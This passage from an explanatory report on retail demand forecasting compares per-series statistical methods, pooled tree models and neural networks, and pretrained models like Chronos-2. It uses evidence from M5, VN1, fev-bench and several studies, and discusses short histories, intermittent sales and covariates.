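In a second test, CDLF forecast daily "likes" for 12 open language models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, using five days of data to predict the next five. Removing similar items' histories raised its error by 13%, and removing the item descriptions raised it by 5%. The test covered only 24 short periods and used likes rather than sales. The study supports learning from similar products, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test DeepAR, CNN-QR or Prophet, so it doesn't show how well any of the three does this.

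### Experiments that lengthen the history

Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019), in *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting*, varied the amount of history given to each forecasting method. They took 90 series from fields such as health care, physics and economics, and cut each to 1,000 values. They tested five statistical methods, including ARIMA and exponential smoothing, and five machine-learning methods, including random forests. They fitted each method to the first 18 values of a series, then added one value at a time and forecast the next one each time.

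Cerqueira and colleagues found that statistical methods were more accurate on short histories and machine-learning methods were more accurate on longer ones. An earlier study had favoured statistical methods, but none of its series had more than 144 values, and statistical methods were still more accurate at that length in Cerqueira and colleagues' tests. When they forecast 18 values ahead, the machine-learning methods became as accurate as the statistical ones as the histories grew, but not more accurate. This may be because the machine-learning methods used their own forecasts as inputs.

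A series of 144 values covers 12 years of monthly sales, nearly three years of weekly sales or about five months of daily sales. Few products have 12 years of history, so a flexible model fitted to one product's monthly sales will rarely have enough data. The ice cream's 60 months of sales are still a short history compared with 144 values.

All ten methods worked on one series at a time, so the experiment doesn't test pooling, and none was a neural network. In the simulation study and in Bai and Chu's tests on real demand, sharing information helped most when histories were short. No published experiment appears to lengthen the history step by step for Prophet, DeepAR and CNN-QR on retail sales, so it is unknown how much history Prophet needs to catch up, or whether it does.

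### Old products that rarely sell

When demand is intermittent, meaning that many periods have zero sales, the number of periods with sales can matter more than the length of a product's history. The next table uses five datasets from Damato and colleagues. The third column divides the length of the history by the average interval between sales to estimate roughly how many periods had sales. The last two columns show the loss at the 90% quantile for two per-series methods. One uses the quantiles of the product's past sales, and the other, iETS, applies exponential smoothing separately to the chance of a sale and to its size.

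| Data | Periods of history | Periods with sales | Loss, past quantiles | Loss, iETS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart, daily | 1,941 | 313 | 1.54 | 1.31 |
| Online shop, daily | 76 | 8 | 3.20 | 3.23 |
| Vehicles, monthly | 18 | 14 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| Car parts, monthly | 45 | 8 | 1.19 | 1.11 |
| Royal Air Force spare parts, monthly | 72 | 7 | 1.10 | 1.08 |

The spare parts have four times as many months of history as the vehicles but only half as many months with demand. Smoothing improved the forecasts by 15% on the Walmart data, where a typical product had sales on about 300 days. It made no difference for the vehicles and little for the spare parts. Both have so few sales that a real change in demand is hard to tell from chance.

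Prophet is poorly suited to slow-selling products. It treats random variation as normally distributed, so its forecast intervals for these products can include negative sales. If a new spice sells nothing in its first six months, Prophet's code skips the fitting and sets the noise level to zero. The forecast is then zero with practically no uncertainty. AWS lists DeepAR+, CNN-QR and the NPTS baseline as suitable for sparse data, and Prophet, ARIMA and exponential smoothing as unsuitable.

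### Count distributions and pooled data

DeepAR's negative binomial distribution rules out negative sales and allows both a high chance of zero and an occasional large order. But it has only one peak, so it fits poorly when customers buy a product in batches. Suppose a restaurant buys six tins of saffron in one week out of five, and nobody else buys any. A negative binomial with the same mean and variance gives a 61% chance of no sales in a week, when the true chance is 80%, and a 15% chance of selling exactly one tin, which never happens. Its 90% quantile is four tins, so a shop that stocked four would be two short whenever the restaurant ordered.

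A hurdle distribution solves this by modelling the chance of any sale separately from the size of the sale. The Tweedie distribution instead combines a chance of zero with a long-tailed continuous distribution for positive sales. *Forecasting intermittent time series with Gaussian Processes and Tweedie likelihood* (2025) used it in a per-series model and found that it estimated the highest quantiles accurately. Damato and colleagues then tried it in TiDE, a simple shared network. It had a lower loss than the negative binomial at the 99% quantile on all five datasets, but neither was consistently better at the 90% quantile.

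Estimating these distributions requires data on large orders, and a single slow-selling product has too few of them. Each vehicle has only 18 monthly sales figures, so the 99% quantile of its past sales is roughly its best month so far, and the true 99% quantile is probably higher. At that quantile, the loss for the vehicles was 4.16 for past quantiles and 2.62 for the best per-series model. A shared network trained on 5,000 spare parts, with about seven active months each, can learn the size of rare orders from some 35,000 examples.

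In Damato and colleagues' tests, the simpler shared networks were generally more accurate than the per-series models at the 80%, 90% and 95% quantiles. The exception was spare parts, where forecasts taken from the quantiles of each part's past demand were more accurate than the shared networks at the 80% and 90% levels and on squared error. This suggests that when demand is very sparse and erratic, even 5,000 series may not reveal a useful pattern.

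### Croston's method

J. D. Croston published the classic per-series method for intermittent demand in 1972. It smooths the size of the sales and the interval between them separately, then divides the size by the interval. If a product sells eight units every 16 weeks, the forecast is 8 ÷ 16 = 0.5 units a week. A product that sells one unit every two weeks gets the same forecast, but the shop needs very different stocks of the two. Damato and colleagues left Croston's method out of their tests because it doesn't produce a distribution. iETS also models size and occurrence separately, but it does produce a distribution.

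Salinas and colleagues did include Croston's method in their original DeepAR tests. Here are the average losses at the median, relative to the best earlier method on each dataset:

| Data | DeepAR | Exponential smoothing | Croston |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,046 car parts | 0.95 | 1.35 | 1.97 |
| 39,700 Amazon products | 0.76 | 0.97 | 1.20 |
| 534,884 Amazon products | 0.81 | 1.01 | 1.34 |

The score exaggerates DeepAR's lead because Croston's method forecasts average demand, which this score, like WAPE, penalises for slow-selling products. Ordinary exponential smoothing also forecasts average demand, but it still beat Croston's method on all three datasets. A company that already uses Croston's method should therefore compare it with iETS or a count model before considering a neural network.

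### Can a history be too long?

In Cerqueira and colleagues' experiment, the errors of both groups of methods tended to fall as the histories grew longer. Shop sales may be less stable than those series because rivals open, prices change and customers lose interest, which makes older data less useful for predicting demand.

Old sales are worth keeping when the market has changed less than sales normally vary. For example, a brand of biscuits might have five years of sales. December added 30 packs in each of the first four years, but last year a rival arrived and the true effect fell to 10. A model that averages all five years equally, as a fixed seasonal pattern roughly does, estimates 26 packs, which is 16 too many. Using only last year removes that bias but relies on a single December. If random variation in one December is 10 packs, the typical error is 10 with last year alone and 17 with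 all five years. If the effect had fallen only to 25, using all five years would have given the better estimate, with an error of 6.

Some methods choose automatically how much history to use. The Markov Walk model in Damato and colleagues' comparison tries several starting points for each product's history and keeps the one that gives the best forecasts for a validation period. Bai and Chu's model gives old sales less weight. Prophet's trend can change when the market does, but its default yearly pattern stays the same throughout the history. A user who knows when a competitor entered the market can remove the earlier years if enough data remain.

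Croston's method updates its forecast only when there is a sale, so if customers stop buying a product, the forecast stays at its last value indefinitely.

Training one model on many products makes it easier to discard old data. If a company keeps only the last two years, a model fitted to a single product has two Decembers of sales to learn from, while a network trained on 10,000 products has 20,000. These all come from the same two Christmas seasons, however, so one unusual year would still distort the shared pattern.

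## What do forecasting competitions and retail benchmarks show?

In a forecasting competition, the organisers publish sales histories or other time series, hold back the last few weeks and score every entry against them. The best known are the M competitions. Simple statistical methods did as well as complicated ones in the first three, but a more complex method won M4 in 2018. It combined exponential smoothing for each series with a recurrent network trained on many series. The runner-up used XGBoost, trained on all the series, to weight the forecasts of standard methods fitted to each series separately.

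*The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that both entries were only about as accurate as the median of four statistical methods. M4 was also very different from a retailer's forecasting problem, because most of its 100,000 series were unrelated and came without prices or promotions.

### The M5 competition

The M5 competition used more than five years of daily sales from Walmart. The data covered 3,049 products in ten stores, or 30,490 item-store series. Entrants had to forecast the next 28 days of sales. They also received weekly prices, the dates of holidays and sporting events, and the days on which shoppers could spend federal food benefits.

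The organisers divided each forecast's root mean squared error by that of a "same as yesterday" forecast on the training history. They then added up the item-store forecasts at 11 higher levels, such as departments, stores and the whole company. Within each level, series with higher revenue counted for more, and all 12 levels had equal weight in the final score.

The strongest of the organisers' 24 benchmarks was exponential smoothing, fitted separately to each item-store series. Only 415 of the 5,507 teams (7.5%) beat it. More than half did worse than a forecast that sales would be the same as yesterday. Many of these were probably casual entries, since most teams made a single submission, but some teams had a better submission than the one they chose. If every team had chosen its best, 672 would have beaten exponential smoothing.

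The winner was YeonJun Im, an undergraduate at a South Korean university, whose score was 22.4% better than that of exponential smoothing.

### How the winning entry worked

Im used LightGBM, a program that fits gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree splits the rows of a table with yes-or-no questions and forecasts the average of each resulting group. For bread, the first tree might separate weekends from weekdays and forecast 14 loaves for weekends and 8 for weekdays. If these forecasts are 3 loaves too low on promotion days, the next tree can separate those days from the rest and add part of the missing 3. Each later tree corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones.

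Im fitted each model to a table with rows from many products, which made the models global. The tables had columns for past sales, prices, promotions, events, the calendar and each item's identity.

Im, however, trained models on 110 groups of series instead of one model on everything. There were 10 groups for stores, 30 for categories within a store and 70 for departments within a store. The department groups were the smallest, with an average of 436 series. Im trained a recursive and a direct model for each group, 220 models in all, and averaged the forecasts of the six models that covered each item. In Im's backtests, the recursive models were more accurate on average but less stable, so Im kept both kinds.

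### Why the margin shrank for single products

The winner's advantage was large for totals and small for individual items. The table also includes the third-placed team, which used networks of the same type as DeepAR. Lower scores are better.

| Level | Series | Exponential smoothing | Winner (trees) | Third place (networks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company | 1 | 0.426 | 0.199 | 0.236 |
| Store | 10 | 0.580 | 0.400 | 0.421 |
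| Department in one store | 70 | 0.728 | 0.573 | 0.600 |
| Product, all stores | 3,049 | 1.012 | 0.966 | 0.950 |
| Product in one store | 30,490 | 0.915 | 0.884 | 0.875 |
| Average of all 12 levels | 42,840 | 0.671 | 0.520 | 0.536 |

The winner's error was 53% lower than that of exponential smoothing for the company total but only 3.4% lower for a single product in one store. The average improvement among the top 50 teams also fell, from 40% for the company total to 3% at the three product levels.

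Random variation explains most of this. Suppose a shop has 100 products, and each forecast has a random error of 3 units and is also 0.5 units too low because the model doesn't account for a holiday. The typical error for one product is √(3² + 0.5²) = 3.04 units. A better model that accounts for the holiday reduces it to 3.00, or by just over 1%. When the forecasts are added together, the random errors largely cancel out and come to 30 units, while the holiday errors add up to 50. The same improvement reduces the typical error in the total from √(30² + 50²) = 58 units to 30, or by almost half.

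The nine levels above single products contain only 154 series but make up three-quarters of the score. A method like Im's could help a chain a lot if it plans staffing or deliveries for whole stores, but a shop that orders each product separately would have gained about 3%. Makridakis and colleagues argue that even small gains in accuracy can reduce stock considerably, but they had no cost data to test this on M5.

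Luck also helps a team come first among 5,507 in a single four-week test, so a company that copied Im's method should expect a somewhat smaller gain. But luck can't explain most of the margin over exponential smoothing, since 42 teams beat it by more than 15%.

The weighting by revenue also affected the rankings. When the organisers ranked the top 50 teams on every series and counted all series equally, Im came 13th and the runner-up, Matthias Anderer, did worse than exponential smoothing.

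### DeepAR and MQ-CNN on the Walmart data

Yunho Jeon and Sihyeon Seong took third place by averaging 43 LSTM networks, which forecast recursively as DeepAR does. They gave the networks about 100 inputs and used a Tweedie distribution instead of DeepAR's usual one. Among the top 50 teams, theirs had the lowest error for products across all stores and within each state, and matched the best for products in single stores. Im's trees did better at the higher levels of aggregation. So M5 doesn't show that trees are better than networks for ordering individual products.

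Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022), in *The M5 uncertainty competition*, describe a parallel contest on the same sales that scored whole distributions. Its winner also used boosted trees. Januschowski, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting with trees*, compared that entry with Amazon's networks after the contest. These are their quantile losses for products in single stores:

| Method | Median | 97.5% quantile | 99.5% quantile | Average of nine quantiles |
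|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest winner (trees) | 0.698 | 0.182 | 0.055 | 0.336 |
| DeepAR, negative binomial | 0.705 | 0.202 | 0.074 | 0.347 |
| MQ-CNN, default settings | 0.712 | 0.213 | 0.084 | 0.351 |
| DeepAR, default (Student's t) | 0.766 | 0.430 | 0.310 | 0.440 |

MQ-CNN's average loss was 4.5% higher than the winner's, and lower than that of three of the contest's top five entries at this level. DeepAR did slightly better than MQ-CNN, but only after the researchers replaced its default distribution, Student's t. With the default, its loss at the 99.5% quantile was more than four times as high. A company that tried DeepAR only with default settings might conclude that the network forecasts retail sales poorly.

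Januschowski and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, had expected deep learning to win M5. They attribute the success of tree-based models mainly to reliability. LightGBM, a tree-based method, accepts missing values and categorical inputs, needs no scaling and has good default settings, so entrants could spend their time on inputs and backtests. One entry with very few prepared inputs still came 59th. They think neural networks can be just as competitive but take more expertise.

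Tree models are less convenient for quantiles because they normally output a single value. On the five sparse datasets described earlier, Damato and colleagues found that LightGBM gave good single-value forecasts but was less competitive when they adapted it to output a distribution. Large transformer networks were less accurate than the small network TiDE and needed much more computation.

### How much did pooling contribute?

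Makridakis and colleagues credit much of the success in M5 to "cross-learning", their term for pooling. They report that essentially all of the top 50 teams used it, though they obtained descriptions of only 17 of those methods. The winning entries differed from exponential smoothing in several ways at once: they pooled data, used prices and events, and could represent nonlinear patterns.

Two pairs of benchmarks come closer to isolating the effect of pooling. For both a small neural network and a random forest (an average of many decision trees), the organisers trained one version on each series separately and another on all series together. Each model used the previous 14 days of sales to make its forecasts.

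| Benchmark | Products in single stores | Average of all 12 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, per series | 0.943 | 0.977 |
| Neural network, pooled | 0.920 | 0.961 |
| Random forest, per series | 0.940 | 1.010 |
| Random forest, pooled | 0.932 | 1.065 |
| Exponential smoothing, per series | 0.915 | 0.671 |

Pooling reduced the error for single products by 2.4% with the network and 0.9% with the random forest, but it made the random forest's overall score worse. Exponential smoothing beat all four models. The comparison isn't perfect, because the pooled models learned from only three short windows per series and were also given how often each item sold and how much its sales varied. Still, it gives no reason to think that pooling past sales alone produced the 22.4%.

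Covariates are the other candidate. The organisers ran exponential smoothing on the company total with and without event and food-benefit days, then split the forecasts among the products. Adding these days reduced the error by 25.5% for the company total but made no difference for single products. Anderer's trees, which helped to win second place, used calendar effects and prices but not past sales. Anderer then adjusted their forecasts to match the trend in sales at higher levels.

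Pooling also makes covariates such as price more useful, since few products have enough price changes for a model to estimate the price effect from their own data. None of the 24 benchmarks was a per-series model that used the product's own prices, so the M5 results can't show how much of the gain from prices depended on pooling. The benchmarks also didn't include Prophet. The entry most similar to it combined a Prophet-like model with boosted trees and finished 36th.

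### Global models without deep learning

A pooled linear regression can use the same prices, dates and past sales as boosted trees. Zanotti (2025), in *The cost of ensembling*, tested ten global models on two retail datasets, including M5. The data for the other came from VN1, a competition in September and October 2024. VN1's entrants forecast 13 weeks of sales for 15,053 products from 46 retailers, mainly American online sellers. These are the scaled root mean squared errors for some of the models:

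| Global model | M5 | VN1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.760 | 6.535 |
| XGBoost | 0.739 | 1.898 |
| LightGBM | 0.755 | 3.540 |
| Simple neural network | 0.804 | 1.554 |
| N-BEATS, a deep network | 0.799 | 1.704 |
| Average of the two best models | 0.741 | 1.478 |

On M5, linear regression was within 3% of the best model and had a lower error than any of the neural networks, so deep learning was not necessary for good forecasts there. On VN1, however, linear regression did worst and the simple neural network did best. An average error as high as 6.5 probably means that the forecasts for some products were far off. Zanotti points out that M5 has more data and richer covariates, and that competitors had already found good settings for it.

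LightGBM looked better in the VN1 contest itself. The forecasting journal Foresight (2025) reports that LightGBM and averages of several models performed well, but that surprisingly few participants beat a forecast of no change. According to Nixtla's *VN1 Forecasting Competition*, the top five scores differed by less than 4%, from 0.4637 for the winner to 0.4808 for fifth place, on a measure that combined accuracy and bias.

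Zanotti also tested how often global models need retraining. When forecasts were averaged across several fast models, going a year without retraining raised the error by less than 2% on M5 and less than 3% on VN1. Retraining less often can therefore save a lot of computing time with little loss of accuracy, at least while demand patterns stay fairly stable.

### A 26-week forecast for 446 stores

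Hobor, Brčić and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative analysis of modern machine learning models for retail sales forecasting*, tested how widely to pool. They used 46,841 daily series of hygiene products from a retailer in Southeast Europe. The average series was 727 days long and had no sales on 492 of them. Each global method had either one model for each of 27 product groups or one for the whole category. The researchers forecast daily sales over 26 weeks and scored the weekly totals:

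| Method | One model per group | One model for the category |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 4.83 | 5.05 |
| LightGBM | 4.85 | 4.95 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 7.77 | 14.06 |
| N-BEATS | 13.63 | 13.74 |

The root mean squared error was 12.02 for a simple mean and 26.03 for exponential smoothing. Hobor and colleagues conclude that localised tree models are best for physical shops, but these models were still pooled, each covering about 1,700 series on average. Pooling more widely made the tree models only 2% to 4% worse, so these results provide little evidence on whether to fit a separate model to each product.

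A more serious problem with the comparison between methods is that the tree models received, for each day, all the sales up to the day before, while the networks forecast all 182 days at once. A planner who makes a 26-week forecast in January doesn't have May's sales when forecasting June. The tree models' scores therefore measure one-day-ahead forecasts, which are much easier.

The team reran the networks with updated data, and they did no better. The rerun makes the comparison somewhat fairer, but the result is strange because recent sales should help. The networks may have trained badly. The paper's results for N-BEATS and a related network, N-HiTS, are also identical on all eight measures in the whole-category test, which suggests a copying error. By contrast, *Bridging Deep Learning and Integer Linear Programming* found both networks much more accurate than a seasonal decomposition method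 on retail demand, with N-BEATS slightly ahead at a four-week horizon.

In *Bridging Deep Learning and Integer Linear Programming* (2026), though, that method was the only statistical competitor.

Hobor and colleagues also tried filling gaps in the training data with values from another neural network. With one LightGBM model per group, the error more than doubled, from 4.85 to 10.76. The filled-in values varied far less than real sales did. But with one N-BEATS model for the whole category, the error fell from 13.74 to 7.85. A retailer that fills in sales for days without stock should therefore check the effect on each method.

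### Simple methods against Amazon's

Nixtla, a company that develops forecasting software, compared its free statistical package with Amazon Forecast on the M5 data. Amazon's service combined its six algorithms, including DeepAR+, CNN-QR and Prophet, and received covariates. Nixtla's package fitted exponential smoothing and a related method, Theta, to each series using past sales alone. Nixtla's *Amazon’s AutoML vs open source statistical methods* gives these scores on the competition's measure:

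| Level | Per-series statistical methods | Amazon Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Whole company | 0.424 | 1.912 |
| Product, all stores | 1.009 | 1.156 |
| Product in one store | 0.914 | 0.914 |
| Average of all 12 levels | 0.670 | 1.618 |

Amazon Forecast tied with the other method on single products in single stores but scored much worse overall. The gap at higher levels of aggregation arose largely because Nixtla added up Amazon's median forecasts, which gives totals that are too low when many products sell slowly. The competition's measure uses squared errors, which favour forecasts of the average. Amazon Forecast can also output averages, which would have been the right figures to add up.

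The tie is still unfavourable to Amazon, because its service had more information and took 4.1 hours, while the statistical methods took 14 minutes. But the median also puts Amazon at a disadvantage on single products, and a vendor that competes with Amazon ran the test. The result supports using exponential smoothing as a baseline, but it doesn't show that per-series methods are better.

The test by Jung and colleagues on 6,032 online shops has no such conflict of interest. Linear regression and a simple neural network beat DeepAR on squared error in that test. Both seem to have been global models, because the team trained them in much the same way as the larger networks. Linear regression's error was also 7% lower than that of seasonal ARIMA, which fits a separate model to each series, although each of these two methods' errors varied by more than that between test periods.

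The team also tested DeepState, in which a shared network sets the parameters of a separate statistical model for each shop. This resembles the mixture that won M4, but its squared error was no better than a moving average's. Jung and colleagues attribute this to the network's inputs, the calendar and the shop's identity, which contain little information about promotions or changes in a shop's popularity. They also found that the shop sales were harder to predict than the public traffic and electricity data on which researchers often test networks, so good results on those datasets may not carry over to sales.

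### Short and long histories

Few of these tests show how accurately the models forecast demand for new products. The M5 results aren't broken down by length of history, although many of the products went on sale after the data began. Hobor and colleagues used series ranging from two to 1,124 days but report only overall scores. Zanotti removed daily series with two years of data or less and weekly series with three years or less, and Jung and colleagues selected shops with long, unbroken records.

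The main exception is *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* (Iyer and Dabbeeru, 2026), which used nine datasets from four retailers: M5, the Ecuadorian chain Favorita, Breakfast at the Frat, and six product categories from the grocery chain Dominick's. Iyer and Dabbeeru compared LightGBM with their own neural network, which summarises an item's recent sales and carries that summary forward under the planned prices and promotions. They tuned both global models with the same procedure.

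For items with less than 26 weeks since their first sale, the network was clearly more accurate on six of the nine datasets and clearly less accurate on one. For items with long histories, LightGBM was clearly more accurate on six. LightGBM also did better on fast sellers and heavily promoted items. Six of the datasets come from one chain, so these counts are weaker evidence than they would be if all nine datasets were independent.

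Iyer and Dabbeeru also kept a fifth of the items out of training and forecast their sales from recent sales. The network's forecasts were within 11% of actual sales on every dataset. LightGBM's forecasts were sometimes as low as two-thirds of actual sales, mainly because it had learned to rely on item labels, which carry no information about items left out of training. Without the labels, LightGBM lost much less accuracy on these items, but it was still less accurate than the network on four of five datasets. A retailer that often adds products should therefore test LightGBM with and without item labels.

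Neither experiment covers products with no sales. Januschowski and colleagues write that before Amazon switched to deep learning, it used random forests to forecast demand for products with little or no history, because the forests could use many product details without much preparation. They don't report how accurate those forecasts were.

Iyer and Dabbeeru's results help a company choose between two kinds of global model for new products. They don't show how much either would improve on a per-series method, because the study compared only boosted trees, two kinds of trained network and models pretrained on other data.

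## What changes when the shared model was trained on other organisations' data?

A pretrained forecasting model, often called a foundation model, extends pooling beyond one company's data. Its developers train a network once on a very large collection of series, such as electricity use, traffic, web visits and artificial data. A retailer can then input a product's recent sales and get a forecast without fitting anything, which forecasters call zero-shot use.

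If one function can forecast unrelated series such as sales of ice cream, soup and light bulbs from long enough histories, as argued earlier, it can also forecast a product that was not in its training data. The network's weights stay fixed, and the product's own history determines which learned patterns the forecast follows.

### How Chronos-2 makes a forecast

Amazon first described Chronos-2 in October 2025, and *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account of the model. It is a transformer, a type of network that combines its inputs using weights that depend on those inputs. It has 120 million parameters, about 5,000 times as many as DeepAR's default network.

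Suppose a shop has 104 weeks of sales and prices for a brand of crisps, and has planned its prices for the next 13 weeks. The software treats sales and prices as two rows of numbers. It rescales each row by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, then applies the inverse hyperbolic sine, which compresses large values. If sales average 100 packs with a standard deviation of 20, a week with 160 packs becomes 3 after rescaling and 1.8 after compression. A week with 700 packs becomes 30 and then 4.1, so one unusually large order can't dominate the input.

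The software next cuts each row into patches of 16 weeks, which gives seven patches for the past and one for the future. The future patch is blank for sales but contains the planned prices. A small network turns each patch into a list of numbers, and the transformer then alternates between two kinds of layer:

- Time attention combines patches within a row. The future sales patch can draw on the patches that cover the same weeks last year.
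- Group attention combines the rows at the same point in time. It links past sales to past prices, and the blank future patch to the planned prices.

Chronos-2 therefore has no stored price effect for the crisps. It works out the effect from the 104 weeks of input each time it makes a forecast. If the price never changed in those weeks, the input contains no evidence of how customers would react to a discount.

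The network outputs 21 quantiles, from 1% to 99%, for each of the 13 weeks at once. The software then reverses the scaling, so an output of 1.0 becomes 100 + 20 × sinh(1.0) = 123.5 packs. Like MQ-CNN, Chronos-2 is trained by minimizing quantile loss, and its weekly outputs can't give the 90% quantile of a four-week total either. The original model, described in *Chronos* (2024), drew one value at a time, as DeepAR does, and couldn't use covariates.

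On a mid-range graphics processor, Chronos-2 takes about 0.8 seconds per 100 series, or roughly 13 minutes for a chain with 100,000.

### What the training data contain

The real training data come from 23 datasets, which cover energy, weather, transport, web visits and cloud computing and include series from the M4 competition. None is a dataset of a retailer's sales. The developers mixed these series to produce about 50 million series and added 10 million artificial ones.

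Each real series in Chronos-2's training data stands alone, without covariates. To teach the model how one series can affect another, the developers generated about 12 million artificial groups of series linked by random formulas. In some groups the effect is immediate, as with a promotion, and in others it is delayed. Chronos-2 has learned about prices only in a very general way, because its training data contain no records of shoppers responding to discounts.

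### Products with little history

Chronos-2 doesn't accept item metadata such as category or brand, so unlike DeepAR, it can't use the category to tell ice cream from soup when their recent sales are the same. It also can't replace a cold-start method, because its accuracy drops when an item has fewer than about ten past values.

An optional cross-learning mode partly solves this. It groups several products, so the forecast for a new ice cream can draw on the summer sales of older ice creams. The model pools this data when it forecasts instead of during training. Ansari and colleagues have found benefits with up to about 256 series in a group, but they warn that unrelated series can make forecasts worse and recommend backtesting with and without the mode.

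A similar grouping was tested on monthly consumer prices for 110 German product groups from 2021 to 2025. When Chronos-2 forecast each series alone, it was about as accurate as ARIMA and exponential smoothing. When it forecast related product groups together, it beat both on most series. For short monthly histories like the Bosnian distributor's, Chronos-2's developers advise comparing it with statistical methods.

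### The main alternatives

Google's TimesFM 2.5, Salesforce's Moirai 2.0 and TiRex, from the Austrian company NXAI, all forecast each series from its own past. A comparison in Ansari, Shchur and colleagues' *Chronos-2* (2025), the first report on Amazon's model, lists none of the three as accepting covariates, such as planned prices and promotions. TimesFM 2.5 does have a separate method for adding them, which fits a linear regression on the covariates and uses the pretrained network to forecast whatever the regression leaves unexplained. Nixtla sells TimeGPT as a service. In October 2026, the French company Mistral released Timestral 1.0, which accepts planned prices and promotions directly.

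### Scores on general benchmarks

Two large public benchmarks compare pretrained models with older methods. *GIFT-Eval* (2024) has 97 tasks, many with frequent readings and long horizons. *fev-bench* has 100 tasks in seven fields, 46 of them with covariates. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), who assembled it, found that most pretrained models lost accuracy by ignoring the covariates.

Ansari and colleagues report results on both, and on an older set of 27 tasks with shorter histories. The scores below are the percentage reduction in each method's quantile loss relative to a seasonal naive forecast, so higher is better.

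| Method | fev-bench | Shorter histories | GIFT-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 47.3 | 46.6 | 51.4 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 51.0 |
| TiRex | 42.6 | 41.7 | 50.2 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 39.3 | 40.9 | 48.4 |
| DeepAR | 29.1 | 29.9 | 14.7 |
| ARIMA, per series | 20.6 | 30.4 | 8.8 |
| Average of statistical methods, per series | 20.2 | 33.0 | 10.3 |

On fev-bench, Chronos-2's loss was 26% lower than DeepAR's (0.527 against 0.709). The review *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) includes a snapshot of GIFT-Eval's results in which all three pretrained models beat every statistical and neural method. Chronos-2's lead over TimesFM on GIFT-Eval could be due to chance.

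Chronos-2's lead is smaller for single-figure forecasts on the shorter histories, where its error was 10% lower than DeepAR's and 9% lower than the statistical average's. Even these shorter histories average just under 300 values, which would be almost six years of weekly sales.

The tables include neither Prophet nor a CNN-based quantile forecaster. Several features of the comparison also favour the pretrained models. Amazon staff developed both Chronos-2 and fev-bench. They gave DeepAR plenty of training time but do not mention searching for better settings, although a different distribution reduced DeepAR's loss by about a fifth on the M5 data. ARIMA failed to finish 10 of the fev-bench tasks and the statistical average failed to finish 11, and both received the seasonal naive score for those tasks.

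More importantly for a retailer, 34 of the 100 tasks in fev-bench contain only one series, though often with several variables, so a network like DeepAR has little to pool. All 12 tasks with more than 1,000 series are retail tasks, and a model trained on the company's own catalogue should do best on those. fev-bench has 20 retail tasks, but Ansari and colleagues don't give separate scores for them. Many of the 20 use the same data at daily, weekly and monthly intervals, so they are less varied than they look. Some also measure orders or transactions instead of product sales.

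### Scores on retail sales

Iyer and Dabbeeru tested pretrained models on their nine retail datasets without further training. They forecast eight weeks or 28 days ahead and scored every level from single products in single stores up to the whole chain. The table shows the average scaled error, where lower is better. The Dominick's row averages six product categories. The Temporal Fusion Transformer is a global network that accepts prices and promotions.

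| Data | LightGBM, tuned | Temporal Fusion Transformer, untuned | TimesFM with prices and promotions | TimesFM, past sales only | Seasonal naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5 | 0.697 | 1.155 | 0.982 | 0.964 | 1.146 |
| Favorita | 0.448 | 0.901 | 0.501 | 0.518 | 0.662 |
| Breakfast at the Frat | 0.494 | 0.571 | 0.482 | 0.691 | 1.038 |
| Dominick's | 0.602 | 0.732 | 0.685 | 0.807 | 1.153 |

LightGBM, trained on each retailer's own sales, beat TimesFM on eight of the nine datasets. On M5, TimesFM's error was about 40% higher than LightGBM's. But TimesFM, when given prices and promotions, beat the Temporal Fusion Transformer on seven datasets, even though that network was trained on the retailer's own sales. So a pretrained model might be better for a company that would otherwise train a network without tuning it, but probably not for one that can tune LightGBM.

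This test included Chronos-Bolt, whose error on M5 was 1.184, but not its successor, Chronos-2. On fev-bench, Chronos-2's error is 12% lower than Chronos-Bolt's. An improvement of that size on M5 would still leave Chronos-2 with a much higher error than LightGBM.

Adding planned prices and promotions reduced TimesFM's error by 30% on Breakfast at the Frat and 15% on Dominick's, but slightly increased it on M5. Iyer and Dabbeeru fitted the regression for these inputs to groups of 2,048 series from the retailer's own data, estimating one average price effect for each group. So even with a pretrained model, they still pooled some data across the company's products.

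Covariates can also make forecasts much worse. With prices and promotions as inputs, Timestral's error on Dominick's painkillers was 13.9, compared with 0.72 for TimesFM. The researchers had averaged Timestral's quantiles to get a single forecast, and a few of the highest quantiles were enormous. *t₀* (2026), which presents another pretrained model, reports that covariates with known future values improved the model's forecasts on average across fev-bench but made them worse on 11 of 30 tasks, by up to 15%.

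TimesFM was also weak at long range on M5. Given only past sales, it had an error of 1.71 for forecasts a full year ahead, while repeating the previous year's sales had an error of 1.06. TimesFM beat that simple forecast on all six Dominick's categories.

### Does more outside data always help?

Iyer and Dabbeeru tested whether pooling data across companies is useful in itself by adding data from other categories or retailers to the training sets of LightGBM and their own network. The added data lowered the error by at most 0.003 on any dataset and often raised it. When LightGBM was trained on M5 and Favorita together, its error on M5 rose from 0.697 to 0.851.

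Pretraining uses far more series, and more varied ones, than pooling data from two retailers. A network trained on tens of millions of series has to infer from each history what kind of series it is forecasting. LightGBM trained on two retailers can instead learn rules that improve forecasts for one and worsen them for the other. The two-retailer result is a reason not to expect a benefit from a data-sharing agreement with one or two similar companies.

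### A test on recent private data

Nascimento's (2025) thesis, *Comparative Analysis of Classical Models and Foundation Models for Retail Sales Forecasting*, tested two pretrained models, TimeGPT-1 and Moirai, against Prophet, seasonal ARIMA and Holt-Winters (a version of exponential smoothing with a trend and seasons). The market research company GfK supplied the data, which were weekly Portuguese sales of camcorders, tablets and toys from 2022 to 2024. The forecast periods were March and April 2024, when demand was stable, and November and December.

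The pretrained models were more accurate overall, particularly in the volatile holiday period, while the classical methods remained competitive when seasonal demand was stable. Adding holidays and other external inputs to Prophet didn't consistently improve its forecasts.

These results fit what is known about short histories. By November 2024, Prophet had data from only two previous Christmases, and a pretrained network can detect a seasonal peak with less of a product's own history. But the thesis covers only three series and two periods, and each series is the total for a whole category, so it provides little evidence about forecasting thousands of individual products.

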